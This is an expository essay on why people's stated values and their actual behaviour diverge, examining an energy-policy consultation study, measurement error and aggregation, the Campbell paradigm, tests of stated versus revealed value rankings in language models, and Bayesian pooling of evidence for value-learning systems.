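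Philosophers also disagree about whether a sincere statement can outweigh everything else a person does. Jahn and Beck describe Barak, an attentive partner to Abby until he becomes severely depressed. He stops responding to her needs and working through their disagreements, but still sincerely says he values the relationship. If valuing is an underlying mental state that normally produces attentive behavior, Barak may be right, and his statement is good evidence. If valuing is just a pattern of acting, feeling and deliberating, his statement is one small part of a pattern that mostly suggests he no longer values the relationship. Jahn and Beck do not choose between these accounts, and they show that Scheffler's theory is compatible with both. The theory therefore supports a system that trusts people's words over their conduct only if valuing is an underlying mental state.

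### The Súdwest-Fryslân consultation

Siebert and colleagues turned Scheffler's idea into a set of methods and tested them on the Súdwest-Fryslân energy consultation. Liscio and colleagues later extended the work. In April and May 2020, 1,376 participants answered the question "What do you find important for future decisions on energy policy?" by dividing 100 points among six policies, which the organizers had developed with 45 citizens. Of these, 876 participants explained at least one of their choices in writing, and together they gave 3,229 motivations.

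Four annotators read the motivations, marked words that expressed values and agreed on a list of 18. The researchers kept five that appeared at least 250 times. The table below shows how often the annotators found each value in the motivations for each policy. Italics mark counts below 20.

| | Municipality takes the lead | Residents do it themselves | Market decides | A few large sites | Energy storage | Major energy supplier |
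|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost-effectiveness | 90 | 85 | 102 | 85 | 89 | 58 |
| Nature and landscape | 50 | 29 | *11* | 269 | 27 | 47 |
| Leadership | 349 | 40 | 42 | *13* | *11* | *3* |
| Cooperation | 80 | 131 | 35 | *17* | *13* | 31 |
| Self-determination | 35 | 305 | *7* | *8* | 20 | *16* |
| Average points | 29 | 22 | 9 | 15 | 13 | 5 |
| Example participant's points | 10 | 20 | 30 | 20 | 0 | 20 |

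The researchers treated a value as relevant to a policy if at least 20 motivations for that policy mentioned it. This gave every participant the same starting assumptions about which values each policy serves.

**Method C** uses only choices. For each value, it adds up the points a participant gave to the policies for which that value is relevant. The example participant gave the six policies 10, 20, 30, 20, 0 and 20 points (figures from Liscio and colleagues). Cost-effectiveness is relevant to all six, so it scores 100. Cooperation is relevant to four and scores 10 + 20 + 30 + 20 = 80. Nature and landscape scores 70, leadership 60 and self-determination 30.

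**Method M** uses only motivations and counts how often each value appears in them. Suppose this participant wrote that they gave the market 30 points because companies should take charge, and a few large sites 20 points because this would spare the rest of the countryside. An annotator would label the first reason as leadership and the second as nature and landscape. Those two values would then tie for first with one mention each, and the other three would tie for last with none.

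**Method TB** starts from the ranking by choices and uses motivations to break ties. If two values have the same score and the participant mentioned only one of them, that one ranks higher. The example participant has no ties under method C, so method TB produces the same ranking.

**Method MC** gives motivations priority over choices. When someone explains their support for a policy by mentioning one value, the method treats any value that ranked higher under method C as irrelevant to that support and subtracts the points that value received from the policy. The participant mentioned leadership in the market motivation, so cost-effectiveness and cooperation each lose the 30 points they had received from that policy. Nature and landscape also ranked above leadership, but had no points from the market policy to lose. The participant mentioned nature and landscape in the motivation about large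 sites, so cost-effectiveness loses another 20 points.

| Value | Choices only (C) | MC after the market motivation | MC after both motivations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost-effectiveness | 100 | 70 | 50 |
| Cooperation | 80 | 50 | 50 |
| Nature and landscape | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Leadership | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Self-determination | 30 | 30 | 30 |

Two comments have moved nature and landscape from third place to first, and cost-effectiveness from first to a tie for third. The method changed the ranking only by taking points from values that the participant left out. If the participant also expected the market to be cheap but didn't think it worth writing down, the new ranking understates how much they care about cost.

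**Method MO** deals with conflicts between motivations. Suppose the participant had instead cited leadership to explain the points for the municipality, and self-determination to explain the points for the residents' policy. Both values are relevant to both policies, so the explanations seem to rank them in opposite orders. The method counts each value only for the policy where the participant mentioned it. Leadership loses the 20 points from the residents' policy and falls to 40, while self-determination loses the 10 from the municipality and falls to 20, so leadership still ranks higher.

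The combined method applies MO, then MC, then TB. For the participant with the market and large-site motivations, only MC changes the ranking, so the combined ranking is the one in the table's last column.

### How well the methods matched human judges

To test the methods, the researchers recruited two evaluators who knew about values and this consultation. Without seeing the methods' results, the evaluators read a participant's points and motivations and judged which of two values mattered more to that person. They could also call it a tie or say they didn't know.

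Liscio and colleagues report that the combined method matched the evaluators' shared judgments 2.64 times as often as choices alone (method C). Motivations alone (method M) did almost as well, so adding the points to the motivations improved the match only slightly in this dataset. Method MC also beat C, while MO did slightly worse than C.

The figure of 2.64 warrants caution. The evaluators made 1,047 comparisons and answered "I do not know" in 281 of them. Their usable answers overlapped on 269 comparisons, and they agreed on only 122 of these, or 45%. Their kappa was 0.247, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. The headline result rests on those 122 comparisons, which were probably the easier ones. Evaluators are most likely to agree when a participant wrote about one value and never mentioned the other, which is also when methods based on motivations give their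 clearest answers.

The researchers also drew the comparisons from cases where the methods disagreed. This is an efficient way to find out which method is better, but it leaves out the cases where choices and motivations led to the same answer, so the ratio exaggerates how much a system would gain across all comparisons. The ratio also implies that choices alone matched at most 38% of these disputed judgments, because no method can match more than 100%.

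A more basic problem is that the evaluators read the same motivations that the methods used. If a participant writes about the landscape, an evaluator will tend to conclude that they care about it, and method M will tend to produce the same result. Agreement between them shows that the method's results roughly match a person's reading of the motivations, but not that the participant really ranks their values that way, because neither evaluator could ask. Liscio and colleagues acknowledge this and say that consulting the participants would be the most effective remedy.

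Method C was also a weak comparison. Besides always ranking cost-effectiveness first, it doesn't use much of what participants chose. All five values are relevant to both the municipality's policy and the residents' policy, so points given to either one raise every value equally and can't affect the ranking. Participants gave these two policies an average of 51 of their 100 points.

Yet that choice is informative, because leadership accounts for 349 of the 604 value mentions in motivations for the municipality's policy, and cost-effectiveness for only 90. A method that used those proportions instead of a yes-or-no threshold would give the same person 58 points for leadership and 15 for cost-effectiveness. The threshold probably helps explain why leadership ranked last on average under method C and first under method M. A fair comparison of choices and motivations would need this stronger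 version of method C, which the researchers did not test.

The result depends on details of the method. Siebert and colleagues first reported a ratio of 3.31. They treated cooperation as relevant to the policy of a few large sites, although only 17 motivations mentioned it there, and the later study corrected this. The later combined method also passed each step's corrections to the next step, whereas the earlier one passed on only the ranking. Liscio and colleagues tried two orders for the steps and kept the one with better results, which may make the combined method look slightly better than it is.

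Even a perfect evaluation would not have compared what participants said with choices that had consequences for them. The points were advice to the municipality, and participants gave up nothing of their own by assigning 30 of them to the market. The points are closer to stated comparisons than to the commuter's 20 trips. The study is therefore better evidence about how to combine a judgment with the reasons for it than about whether stated values should take priority over behavior.

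### Asking the most inconsistent participants first

A city can't employ annotators to read every comment in every consultation, so Liscio and colleagues also trained a Dutch language model to label the values in motivations. Its F1 score, which combines the share of correct labels it finds with the share of its labels that are correct, was 0.64 out of 1. The model's errors carried over into the value rankings, which differed from those based on the annotators' labels by an average Kemeny distance of 1.88, roughly the effect of reversing one pair of values.

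The researchers then tested a way to correct the model by asking participants whether its estimates of their values were right. A system can't ask everyone, so their strategy starts with the people whose choices and motivations produce the most different rankings, because a large conflict may reveal a serious error. The example participant would be among the first asked, since the two rankings have a Kemeny distance of 12 out of 20, well above the study's average of 8.0.

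The researchers simulated participants' answers by looking up the annotators' labels instead of asking participants any questions. They first trained the model on the motivations of 10% of the available participants, then added 39 more participants in each of five rounds. For comparison, they also tried choosing participants at random, or choosing the individual motivations for which the model's predictions were least certain.

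All three approaches improved the model at about the same rate and came close to their best performance after using about 30% of the motivations. Starting with the most inconsistent participants was not significantly better than choosing participants at random.

The likely reason is that the distance was a poor measure of inconsistency. People who wrote few comments had most of their values tied under method M, and ties inflate the Kemeny distance. The strategy therefore tended to select people who had written less than average, which gave the model less to learn from. A measure that counted only reversed pairs might do better, because it would ignore ties.

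For many people, a system that prefers considered statements would have none to use and would have to fall back on their choices. Of the 1,376 participants, 500 wrote no motivation. The annotators recorded only 2,098 mentions of the five values across 3,229 motivations, so at least 1,131 motivations mentioned none of them.

### Reasons that people make up

A well-known objection is that people often don't know why they chose something. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reported a study in which shoppers picked the best of four pairs of stockings. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. None mentioned the stockings' position as a reason, and when the researchers asked about it directly, nearly all denied that it had mattered.

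In *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail* (2001), the psychologist Jonathan Haidt similarly argued that moral judgments usually come from quick intuitions and that people produce the reasons afterward, much as a lawyer builds a case for a client. When an interviewer refutes a reason, people often keep the judgment and look for another reason.

These findings challenge the assumption that the values in a motivation are the ones that influenced the choice. If a participant supported the market policy because it was the first one they understood, then justified it by writing about leadership, method MC would wrongly deduct points from other values.

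They are less damaging to Scheffler's idea. Suppose a shopper says they picked the right-hand stockings for the better knit. This explanation is false, since all the pairs had the same knit, but it may still show that the shopper regards a good knit as a reason to buy stockings. The choice is no better as evidence, because it reflects where the stockings were on the table. A system buying stockings for this person would do better to look for a good knit than to choose the pair on the right.

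That defense works only if people sincerely accept the reasons they give. They may instead give socially desirable answers, which they expect others to approve of. A resident who doesn't want a wind turbine spoiling the view from their own house may write to the municipality about preserving the Frisian landscape. The annotators would record nature and landscape, and the evaluators would probably agree, so the study could not distinguish this answer from a sincere one. The most frequently mentioned value was cost-effectiveness, which suggests that participants did not limit themselves to lofty ideals, although they could also expect others to approve of careful use of public money.

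In a footnote responding to Haidt, Liscio and colleagues say they treat valuing as a process of deliberation in order to support public participation and make it legitimate, not to model how individuals make moral decisions. This is a reasonable answer for a city council, which has to justify its energy policy to residents and can publish and debate the reasons they gave. Hidden motives are of little use for that purpose, even if they explain the votes better.

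The reply fits less well with the study's other aims. Liscio and colleagues describe their task as discovering the principles that guide individuals, and suggest the resulting rankings could help align AI systems with human values. The accuracy of the stated reasons matters for both purposes. A transport app doesn't have to justify the commuter's trips to anyone. If the commuter's talk of sustainability is mostly a way to sound responsible, an app that relies on it will recommend a bus pass the commuter never uses.

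## The view that the gap is mostly a measurement problem

Some psychologists think stated values and behavior conflict less often than they seem to. Values are broad, but researchers often compare them with a single act, such as one trip to work. The measurements are also crude, with two or three questionnaire items for each value and sometimes only one observation of behavior. On this view, much of the gap would disappear if researchers compared broad values with broad patterns of behavior and measured both more accurately. A transport app would then have to choose between what a commuter says and how the commuter travels only in the cases where the two really conflict.

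### Matching the question to the behavior

In *Why the famous value-action gap is smaller than you think*, Maio uses the example of his wife, who loves fruit. That doesn't tell him whether she will eat an orange at a particular time next week, since they might have run out of oranges. Her love of fruit should be a much better guide to how much fruit of all kinds she eats over several months.

In 1977 the psychologists Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein turned this idea into a matching principle. They described any behavior by its action, target, context and time, and argued that an attitude predicts behavior well when the question used to measure it matches the behavior on these four elements. The statement "I plan to take the bus to work next week" specifies all four, while "The environment matters to me" specifies none.

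Andrew Davidson and James Jaccard tested the principle in 1979 by asking women about birth control and finding out two years later whether they had used the pill. Pill use correlated at only 0.08 with attitudes toward birth control in general, but at 0.57 with attitudes toward using the pill during the next two years.

Researchers can therefore get a closer match between statements and behavior by asking a narrower question, but this is of limited use to a value-learning system. A commuter who says they will drive on Monday has predicted Monday's trip well but revealed almost nothing about what they would want from a new bus route or a heating system. A system that needs weights it can apply in new situations has to keep asking the broad question and observe a broader range of behavior.

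Russell Weigel and Lee Newman tried this in a New England town in the 1970s. As Maio describes the study, residents first answered questions about their concern for the environment. Three to eight months later, different people invited them to sign and circulate petitions against offshore drilling, nuclear power and car exhaust, to join a litter pick-up, and to put out recycling over eight weeks.

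| Behavior | Variation explained by environmental concern | Equivalent correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Recycling in the fifth week | 1% | 0.10 |
| Recycling over eight weeks | 15% | 0.39 |
| All the actions combined | 36% | 0.60 |

A correlation of 0.60 with behavior that other people recorded months later is strong evidence that people tend to act on their stated concern. But the contrast with the fifth week probably exaggerates the benefit of combining acts. Averaging eight equally informative weeks can multiply a correlation by at most the square root of 8, or about 2.8, unless people who recycle in one week tend to skip the others. That would raise 0.10 to 0.28, well short of 0.39, so the fifth week must have been less informative than most of the others.

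If poor measurement explained most gaps, studies with better measures of attitudes and behavior should find clearly stronger links between the two. *Relative effects of implicit and explicit attitudes on behavior* (2025) checked this across 1,108 studies. It separated explicit attitudes, which people report, from implicit ones, which researchers infer from evidence such as reaction times. Each had a small effect on behavior once the analysis controlled for the other, though explicit attitudes had the larger one. The analysis also tested whether these effects varied with how researchers measured the attitude or the behavior, how much conscious control people had, or how much they might worry about looking good. Few of these factors made a systematic difference, and much of the variation between studies remained unexplained. The analysis covers attitudes, which are usually narrower than values,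 but the results are a reason not to assume that better methods will close most gaps.

### How random error hides a strong link

The case for combining acts rests on a formula that the psychologist Charles Spearman published in 1904. It uses the reliability of a measure, which is the share of the differences in people's scores that reflects real, lasting differences between them. The rest is random error. If the errors in two measures are unrelated, then:

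observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of measure 1 × reliability of measure 2)

Suppose the true correlation between valuing sustainability and living sustainably is 0.8. A questionnaire has a reliability of 0.7, and a single act has a reliability of 0.1. The observed correlation is then:

0.8 × √(0.7 × 0.1) = 0.8 × 0.265 = 0.21

A researcher who saw only the 0.21 might conclude that values hardly matter, although by assumption they matter a great deal.

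The figure of 0.7 for the questionnaire is realistic. *Basic personal values in the midst of the COVID-19 pandemic in Italy* measured four broad types of values in the same people twice and found correlations of 0.71 to 0.78 between the two waves. Some people's values may have changed between waves, in which case the questionnaire's reliability is a little higher than those correlations.

The 0.1 for a single act is an assumption, but there are good reasons to expect a low number. Skimina and colleagues distinguish value traits, which are what matters to a person in general, from value states, which are what matters to them in a particular situation. Someone who cares a lot about benevolence is quicker than others to respond when a situation calls for it, but doesn't act benevolently at every moment. A person can also hold two opposing values and act on them at different times. An observer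 who sees a single act therefore learns little about the person compared with what they learn about the situation.

Averaging several acts raises the reliability, because the random parts tend to cancel out:

reliability of n acts = n × r / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Here r is the reliability of one act. For 15 acts, the formula gives a reliability of 1.5 / 2.4, or 0.625, and the observed correlation rises to 0.8 × √(0.7 × 0.625), or 0.53.

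| Number of acts averaged | Reliability of the average | Observed correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.21 |
| 5 | 0.36 | 0.40 |
| 15 | 0.63 | 0.53 |
| 50 | 0.85 | 0.62 |
| No limit | 1.00 | 0.67 |

Most of the gain comes early. Even with unlimited observations the correlation stops at 0.67, because the questionnaire still contains error.

Researchers can also run the formula backward, dividing an observed correlation by the square root to estimate the true one. This is risky when the reliability is low and nobody has measured it. An observed 0.21 implies a true correlation of 0.8 if single acts have a reliability of 0.1, but only 0.57 if the reliability is 0.2. Someone who wants to show that people live by their values can therefore get a much higher estimate by assuming that behavior is very noisy.

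### Which values show up in behavior

In *Values and Behavior*, Bardi and Schwartz (2003) applied the aggregation idea to all ten of Schwartz's values. They compared how highly people rated each value with how often they did common things that should express it. According to *Do 'good values' lead to 'good' health-behaviours?*, which summarizes the work, the participants were undergraduates, and one of the behaviors for tradition was observing traditional holidays. Correlations between ratings and the combined behaviors were above 0.62 for tradition, hedonism and stimulation, close to the ceiling of 0.67 in the worked example.

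Other values did much worse. Skimina and colleagues found a similar pattern in a different kind of study. They asked 703 people how often they had done each of 209 everyday things over a year, none of which had been picked for its connection to values. The questionnaire used a newer version of Schwartz's list that splits the values into 19 narrower ones.

| Value | Link to behavior in Bardi and Schwartz | Traces in everyday acts in Skimina and colleagues |
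|---|---|---|
| Stimulation | Strong | Clear |
| Tradition | Strong | Clear |
| Self-direction | Moderate | Clear for thought, weak for action |
| Universalism | Moderate | Clear for nature, none for concern or tolerance |
| Hedonism | Moderate | Weak |
| Power | Moderate | Weak |
| Security | Marginal | Weak for society, none for personal safety |
| Conformity | Marginal | Weak for rules, none for avoiding upset |
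| Achievement | Marginal | None |
| Benevolence | Marginal | None |

Random error in the questionnaire does not explain this pattern. Skimina and colleagues report a reliability for each value, based on how closely a person's answers to its items agree. The two kinds of benevolence had reliabilities of 0.76 and 0.78 but were not noticeably related to behavior. Self-direction in thought was clearly related to behavior, although its reliability was only 0.59.

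Bardi and Schwartz suggest that social norms weaken the link between some values and behavior. Nearly everyone feels pressure to keep promises to friends and family, including people who don't rate benevolence highly. If almost everyone keeps them, promise-keeping reveals little about how much someone values benevolence. Few people feel similar pressure to seek thrills, so those who do probably want to. A learner that watched someone keep promises would therefore risk overestimating how much benevolence matters to them. Watching them skydive regularly would give it good evidence that they value stimulation.

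A correlation can also miss a value's influence when people do the same thing for opposite reasons. Skimina and colleagues credit this point to Lönnqvist and colleagues, who call such behaviors value-ambivalent. Suppose half of a charity's donors give out of concern for strangers, which reflects universalism, and the other half give to impress their business partners, which reflects power. Donating may then not correlate with either value, even though every donor acted on one. The learner would have to ask donors why they gave or see what else they do, because more observations of the same act wouldn't help.

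Schwartz and colleagues tested the longer list of values in 2017 with 1,857 people in four countries, who reported their values and rated their own behavior and a partner's. According to Skimina and colleagues' summary, the trade-offs in Schwartz's circle also appeared in behavior, and opposing values often inhibited it. Comparing behavior with one value at a time can therefore miss a link between the two. In the commuter example, concern for sustainability might predict bus trips better among people who care equally about convenience.

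The results don't carry over perfectly to other places. In *Values and Behavior Among Minorities in Southwest China*, 11 of the 19 values correlated more strongly with their own behaviors than with those of any other value. Some of the other eight were near misses. Caring for people close to oneself, for example, correlated most strongly with the behavior for a neighboring value.

The average correlation also obscures differences between people who care about a value and people who don't. Lee, Bardi and colleagues (2022), in *Are value–behavior relations stronger than previously thought?*, used a large and varied sample to estimate the link separately at different levels of value importance. The more highly people rated a value, the more strongly their ratings and behavior were related. The pattern appeared even for behavior that circumstances restrict heavily, such as the share of spending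 that goes to clothes and shoes.

If that holds up, a value-learning system should give more weight to the difference between "like me" and "very much like me" on a questionnaire than to the difference between two low ratings, because the former would be much more informative about behavior. The commuter's gap would also be harder to dismiss, because the commuter put sustainability first, and the link between values and behavior should be strongest for a person's top value.

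### Who reports the behavior

Like much of this research, Lee and colleagues' study relied on people's own reports of what they do. This is a problem for the measurement view because the wish to look good can affect both those reports and people's answers to the values questionnaire. Suppose people's tendency to flatter themselves correlates at 0.5 with their ratings of sustainability and at 0.5 with the number of green acts they report. The ratings and the reported acts will then correlate at 0.25 even if valuing sustainability has no effect on behavior.

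Averaging makes this worse. Spearman's formula assumes that the errors in the two measures are unrelated. If the only thing 15 self-reports share is the respondents' wish to look green, averaging them removes the random error and leaves a very reliable measure of that wish. The correlation with the questionnaire can then rise from 0.21 to 0.53, as in the worked example, even if nobody did what they reported.

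Ratings by other people are a partial check. *Do 'good values' lead to 'good' health-behaviours?* reports that the links between values and behavior in Bardi and Schwartz's work stayed strong when partners or peers rated the participants' behavior. Self-flattery alone would not produce that result. But partners hear much of what a person says about themselves, so someone who talks about sustainability every evening may seem greener than their trips would show.

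Several studies of children avoid self-reports of behavior:

- Misgav, Shachnai and colleagues, in *Personal values and sustained attention as predictors of children's helping behavior*, had 162 eight- and nine-year-olds rank their values and then examined whether they helped. Children who put concern for others above their own success and status helped more.
- Benish-Weisman, Daniel and colleagues, in *The relations between values and prosocial behavior among children*, asked classmates of 586 Australian children to name the ones who behave prosocially, meaning in ways that benefit others. These nominations correlated with the children's values in the expected direction.
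- *Linking self-transcendence values to classroom prosocial behavior* (2025) followed 395 pupils from fourth to fifth grade and used teachers' ratings. Children who had valued concern for others became more prosocial during fifth grade, but the effect ran through how much support for their independence they felt they got from their teachers.

These results make it hard to argue that the link is only an illusion of self-report. They show its direction better than its strength.

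With adults, researchers have often used games in which players divide money or points. In *Relationships between personal human values and social value orientation*, Nezlek (2024) gave 1,655 university students the 21-item PVQ and a short test in which they chose how to split points with someone else. Students who favored fair or generous splits scored higher on benevolence, universalism and conformity. Those who favored themselves scored higher on hedonism, achievement and power.

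Thielmann, Spadaro and Balliet (2020) combined studies that compared personality measures with behavior in such games, and found average correlations between −0.18 and 0.26. Spearman's formula would predict correlations of about this size for a strong link measured with very few decisions, but they would also fit a weak link measured well. Broad and narrow traits could both account for prosocial behavior in the games, which counts against the matching principle. If specificity were the main problem, narrow traits should have had a clear advantage.

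The largest recent analysis of values and prosocial behavior suggests that measurement matters more for some values than others. *Understanding prosocial and antisocial behaviours* (Joyal‑Desmarais, 2024) used four datasets covering 176,216 people in 78 countries. Values and traits focused on other people were generally associated with more prosocial and less antisocial behavior and attitudes, however researchers defined and measured them. The link between self-focused values and traits and prosocial outcomes varied a lot with the country and the measure. A researcher could therefore find a gap for ambition or power in one study and none in the next, even if the people did not differ.

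In *A New Archival Approach to the Study of Values and Value–Behavior Relations*, Bardi, Calogero and Mullen avoided both questionnaires and self-reported behavior. They built a list of words that signal each of Schwartz's values, applied it to American newspapers from 1900 to 2000, and checked the results against objective indicators of behavior, which supported the method. But this evidence is heavily averaged, describing a whole country over a century, so it can't show whether a particular reader lived by the values in the newspaper.

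### Acts that differ in difficulty

Random error can hide a link between values and behavior, but it does not easily explain why the commuter usually drove. Such error in individual trips pushes the share taken by bus toward half, yet the commuter took the bus on only 4 of 20 days. Someone who decided by flipping a fair coin each morning would take the bus that rarely in about 6 of every 1,000 20-day periods. For someone who even slightly favored the bus, it would happen less often.

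A strong correlation between stated values and behavior across people doesn't rule out such reversals either. Suppose three colleagues all put sustainability ahead of convenience, giving it weights of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and take the bus on 8, 6 and 4 days out of 20. Their stated weights correlate perfectly with their bus trips, even though all three drive on most days.

In 2010 the psychologist Florian Kaiser and colleagues revived an explanation that doesn't depend on random error. Donald Campbell had made the argument in 1963 about a famous case of apparent hypocrisy. In the early 1930s the sociologist Richard LaPiere traveled around the United States with a Chinese couple, and only one of about 250 hotels and restaurants turned them away. When he wrote to the same places months later, more than 90% of those that answered said they would not accept Chinese guests.

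Campbell saw no inconsistency. Refusing a guest by letter is easy, while turning away a polite couple at the front desk is awkward, so a mildly prejudiced owner will do only the first. An owner would be inconsistent only if they turned the couple away in person but welcomed them by letter.

Kaiser's version, called the Campbell paradigm, treats answering a questionnaire as one more act that serves a goal, and usually a very easy one. A person does an act when their commitment to the goal is strong enough to overcome its difficulty:

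P(act) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(A − D)))

A is the strength of the person's commitment, and D is the difficulty of the act. Here are the results for the commuter, who has a commitment of 1, and a neighbor, who has a commitment of 3. The difficulties are invented.

| Act | Difficulty | Commuter (A = 1) | Neighbor (A = 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeing that nature matters | −3 | 98% | nearly 100% |
| Recycling this week | −0.5 | 82% | 97% |
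| Taking the bus today | 2.4 | 20% | 65% |
| Giving up the car | 5 | 2% | 12% |

The commuter almost always endorses the value and takes the bus on one day in five, which matches the observed 4 out of 20. A single level of commitment explains both. On this account, the apparent gap arises because endorsing the value is easier than taking the bus.

The formula has the same shape as the noisy-choice model, but the −1.39 behind the commuter's bus share has a different meaning in each. In the noisy-choice calculation it became a low weight on sustainability, while in the Campbell paradigm it is a commitment of 1 minus a difficulty of about 2.4. The commuter's trips alone can't determine this split, since a commitment of 2 and a difficulty of 3.4 would produce the same record. Researchers estimate the difficulties by observing many people and many acts. If even people who have given up flying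 and meat rarely take this bus, then taking it is difficult.

This improves on judging people by one behavior, and it lets a learner use the questionnaire and the trips together. It can also be tested, because it predicts that people who do hard things for a goal will nearly always do the easy ones too. A commuter who takes the bus every day but says the environment doesn't matter doesn't fit that prediction, perhaps because they can't afford a car.

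But "difficulty" covers two things that a value-learning system needs to distinguish. The bus may be a hard choice because it comes only once an hour, or because the commuter enjoys having a car to themselves, and only the second reason is about the commuter's values. The earlier calculation treated convenience as a value with its own weight. Moving it into the difficulty term removes the conflict from the account of the commuter's values but doesn't change the choice they face each morning. Their commitment to sustainability may well be sincere, but they still choose convenience on 16 days out of 20. Whether an app should push for a better bus service or leave the commuter alone depends on the kind of difficulty, which can't be determined from the commitment score.

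### Letting language models answer "it depends"

Mahajan and colleagues ran the closest test of the measurement view on language models, changing the answer options while keeping the values and dilemmas the same. They built on LitmusValues, a 2025 method from Chiu and colleagues. Its 16 values come from documents in which Anthropic and OpenAI set out how their models should behave.

To get the stated ranking, researchers ask a model to choose between the values in every pair, without context, and score each value by the share of comparisons it wins. To get the ranking from choices, they use a collection called AIRiskDilemmas. Chiu and colleagues started with 1,040 short questions, such as whether the model would lie to save a sick child, and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet expand each into ten detailed situations. A language model then labeled the values behind each of the two possible actions, and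 people checked the labels.

When a model picks an action in one of the 3,000 test dilemmas, every value supporting that action scores a win and every value supporting the other action scores a loss. The researchers convert these results into Elo ratings, which are also used in chess and give more credit for beating a highly rated opponent. They then compare the two rankings using Spearman correlation.

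The original method requires a model to pick a side every time. Mahajan and colleagues added two options, one for treating both sides as equal and one for "it depends" or being unable to decide. They tested three combinations on 24 models.

| Stated questions | Dilemmas | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Must choose | Must choose | Correlations vary widely between models; about 0.2 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| May stay neutral | Must choose | Correlations rise across models; about 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B |
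| May stay neutral | May stay neutral | Near zero or negative for many models |

With the new options available, the models gave neutral answers in 48.2% to 100% of their replies to the stated questions, depending on the model. The researchers excluded these answers from the rankings, which explains both the rise and the collapse.

The correlation can rise when the model is allowed to stay neutral on the stated questions, because arbitrary answers no longer affect the ranking. Each value appears in 150 of these questions, since it meets 15 others in both orders and in five wordings. A model might have a firm preference in 50 of the questions about privacy and choose privacy in 40 of them. In the other 100 it has no real preference, and privacy wins half. Creativity might win only 20 of its 50 firm comparisons but 75 of the other 100 because of a quirk of wording. When the model must always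 choose, creativity ranks higher, with 95 wins out of 150 to privacy's 90. When it can stay neutral, the 100 arbitrary answers for each value drop out, and privacy wins 80% of the remaining comparisons while creativity wins 40%. If the model also favors privacy in the dilemmas, the correlation goes up.

Suppose the model may stay neutral in the dilemmas too, and does so 98% of the time. Only 60 of the 3,000 dilemmas then count toward the ranking of 16 values. A value might end up with three wins and two losses, and one different answer would move it several places. Such a ranking is mostly chance, so its correlation with anything tends toward zero. The remaining dilemmas are also unlikely to be typical. A model that usually stays neutral may choose only where one action is plainly wrong, and the winning values then rank high because of how someone wrote the scenario. That could produce negative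 correlations. Some models came close to this, including versions of Mistral's 8B model that stayed neutral in nearly all the dilemmas. The researchers excluded models that were neutral more than 99% of the time.

The rise from 0.2 to 0.7 is good evidence that forcing models to answer abstract questions can create a gap. Consistent with this, among the 16 models with scores on a general capability index, more capable ones had higher correlations when they could stay neutral on the stated questions (0.58), but not when they had to choose every time (−0.2).

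The collapse is harder to interpret. A defender of the measurement view would say it comes from having too few answers left and isn't evidence about the models' values. But the neutral answers may be accurate. Whether truthfulness should come before privacy does depend on the case, and a model that gives a neutral answer may have no general ranking to measure. Mahajan and colleagues lean this way and recommend that researchers include neutral answers in their models of preferences instead of discarding them. A system that kept only the firm answers would learn how to handle the conflicts that were already clear, and would have to guess about the rest.

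To close the gap more directly, the same researchers put each model's stated ranking into its instructions, told it to let the higher-ranked value win every conflict, and reran the dilemmas with forced choices. If the gap came only from poor measurement, this should have done little harm. A few small models improved, but many moved further from their stated ranking, and Claude models consistently did. Liu and colleagues had earlier found that similar instructions improved agreement by about 23% with three values and about 4% with six, so the length of the list may be part of the problem. The instructions also gave the models a strict order, but most of the dilemmas set several values against several others, so the relative weight of each value matters too.

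Even the correlation of 0.7 leaves a good deal of disagreement. Sixteen values form 120 pairs, and two rankings that correlate at 0.7 typically put about 30 of those pairs in opposite orders, compared with a little over 50 at 0.2. Better questions removed perhaps 20 reversals for Llama 3.1 405B, but a system working from its answers would still have to decide which ranking to follow for the other 30.

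## The view that all sources should be pooled as noisy evidence

When two rankings still disagree after better measurement, a system can use both instead of choosing between them. On this view, a person has one set of value weights, and everything they say or do is a noisy reading of it. A questionnaire, a survey comparison and a morning drive to work are like three bathroom scales of different quality. The best estimate lies between their readings, closest to the most reliable one, because every reading carries some information but some are more accurate than others.

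In a pooling system, no source has authority over the others. In the energy consultation, Liscio and colleagues wrote a rule that let motivations override choices. A pooling system would instead give a statement more weight than an action only if there were reason to think statements are less noisy.

### Multiplying the evidence

The method is Bayes' rule. The system starts with a prior, which is how plausible it considers each possible set of weights before seeing any evidence. For each source it also needs a likelihood, the probability that a person with those weights would produce that evidence. It multiplies them all:

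P(w | answers, comparisons, trips) ∝ P(w) × P(answers | w, σ) × P(comparisons | w, β₁) × P(trips | w, β₂)

w is the vector of weights, and ∝ means that the system rescales the results to add up to 1. Each source has its own noise level. β₁ is the noisy-choice model's β for survey comparisons, β₂ is its β for trips, and σ is the typical error in a questionnaire score.

Suppose a system allows only three possible sustainability weights for the commuter and initially assigns them equal probability. In a survey, the commuter says they prefer the bus, but the next morning they drive. The system uses a β of 1 for survey answers, which it treats as unreliable, and a β of 4 for trips.

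| Sustainability weight | Chance of saying "bus" | Chance of driving | Product | Posterior (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.40 | 0.83 | 0.33 | 49% |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 37% |
| 0.7 | 0.60 | 0.17 | 0.10 | 15% |

The posterior is the probability the system assigns to each weight after seeing the evidence. The answer and the trip shift the posterior in opposite directions, and the trip has more influence because its probability varies more from row to row. If the system swapped the two β values, the weight of 0.7 would get the 49% instead. When sources conflict, the result can depend entirely on how reliable the system assumes each one to be.

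Multiplying also assumes that the errors are independent once the weights are fixed. But someone who drives on Monday because the car is already outside will probably drive on Tuesday for the same reason, so multiplying overstates how much information the second trip adds.

### Joint estimation in transport economics

Transport economists developed a practical version around 1990, because neither trip records nor surveys were enough on their own. Records of real trips contain nothing about a train that doesn't run yet. Time and cost also tend to vary together on real routes, which makes it hard to tell which one travelers respond to. A survey can describe a new train and vary its speed and price independently, but respondents don't have to take the train they pick. In *Estimation of switching models from revealed preferences and stated intentions* (1990), Moshe Ben-Akiva and Takayuki Morikawa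 combined both sources to study how commuters choose their transport. They found that stated intentions can help predict behavior if the model corrects for the biases and errors in them.

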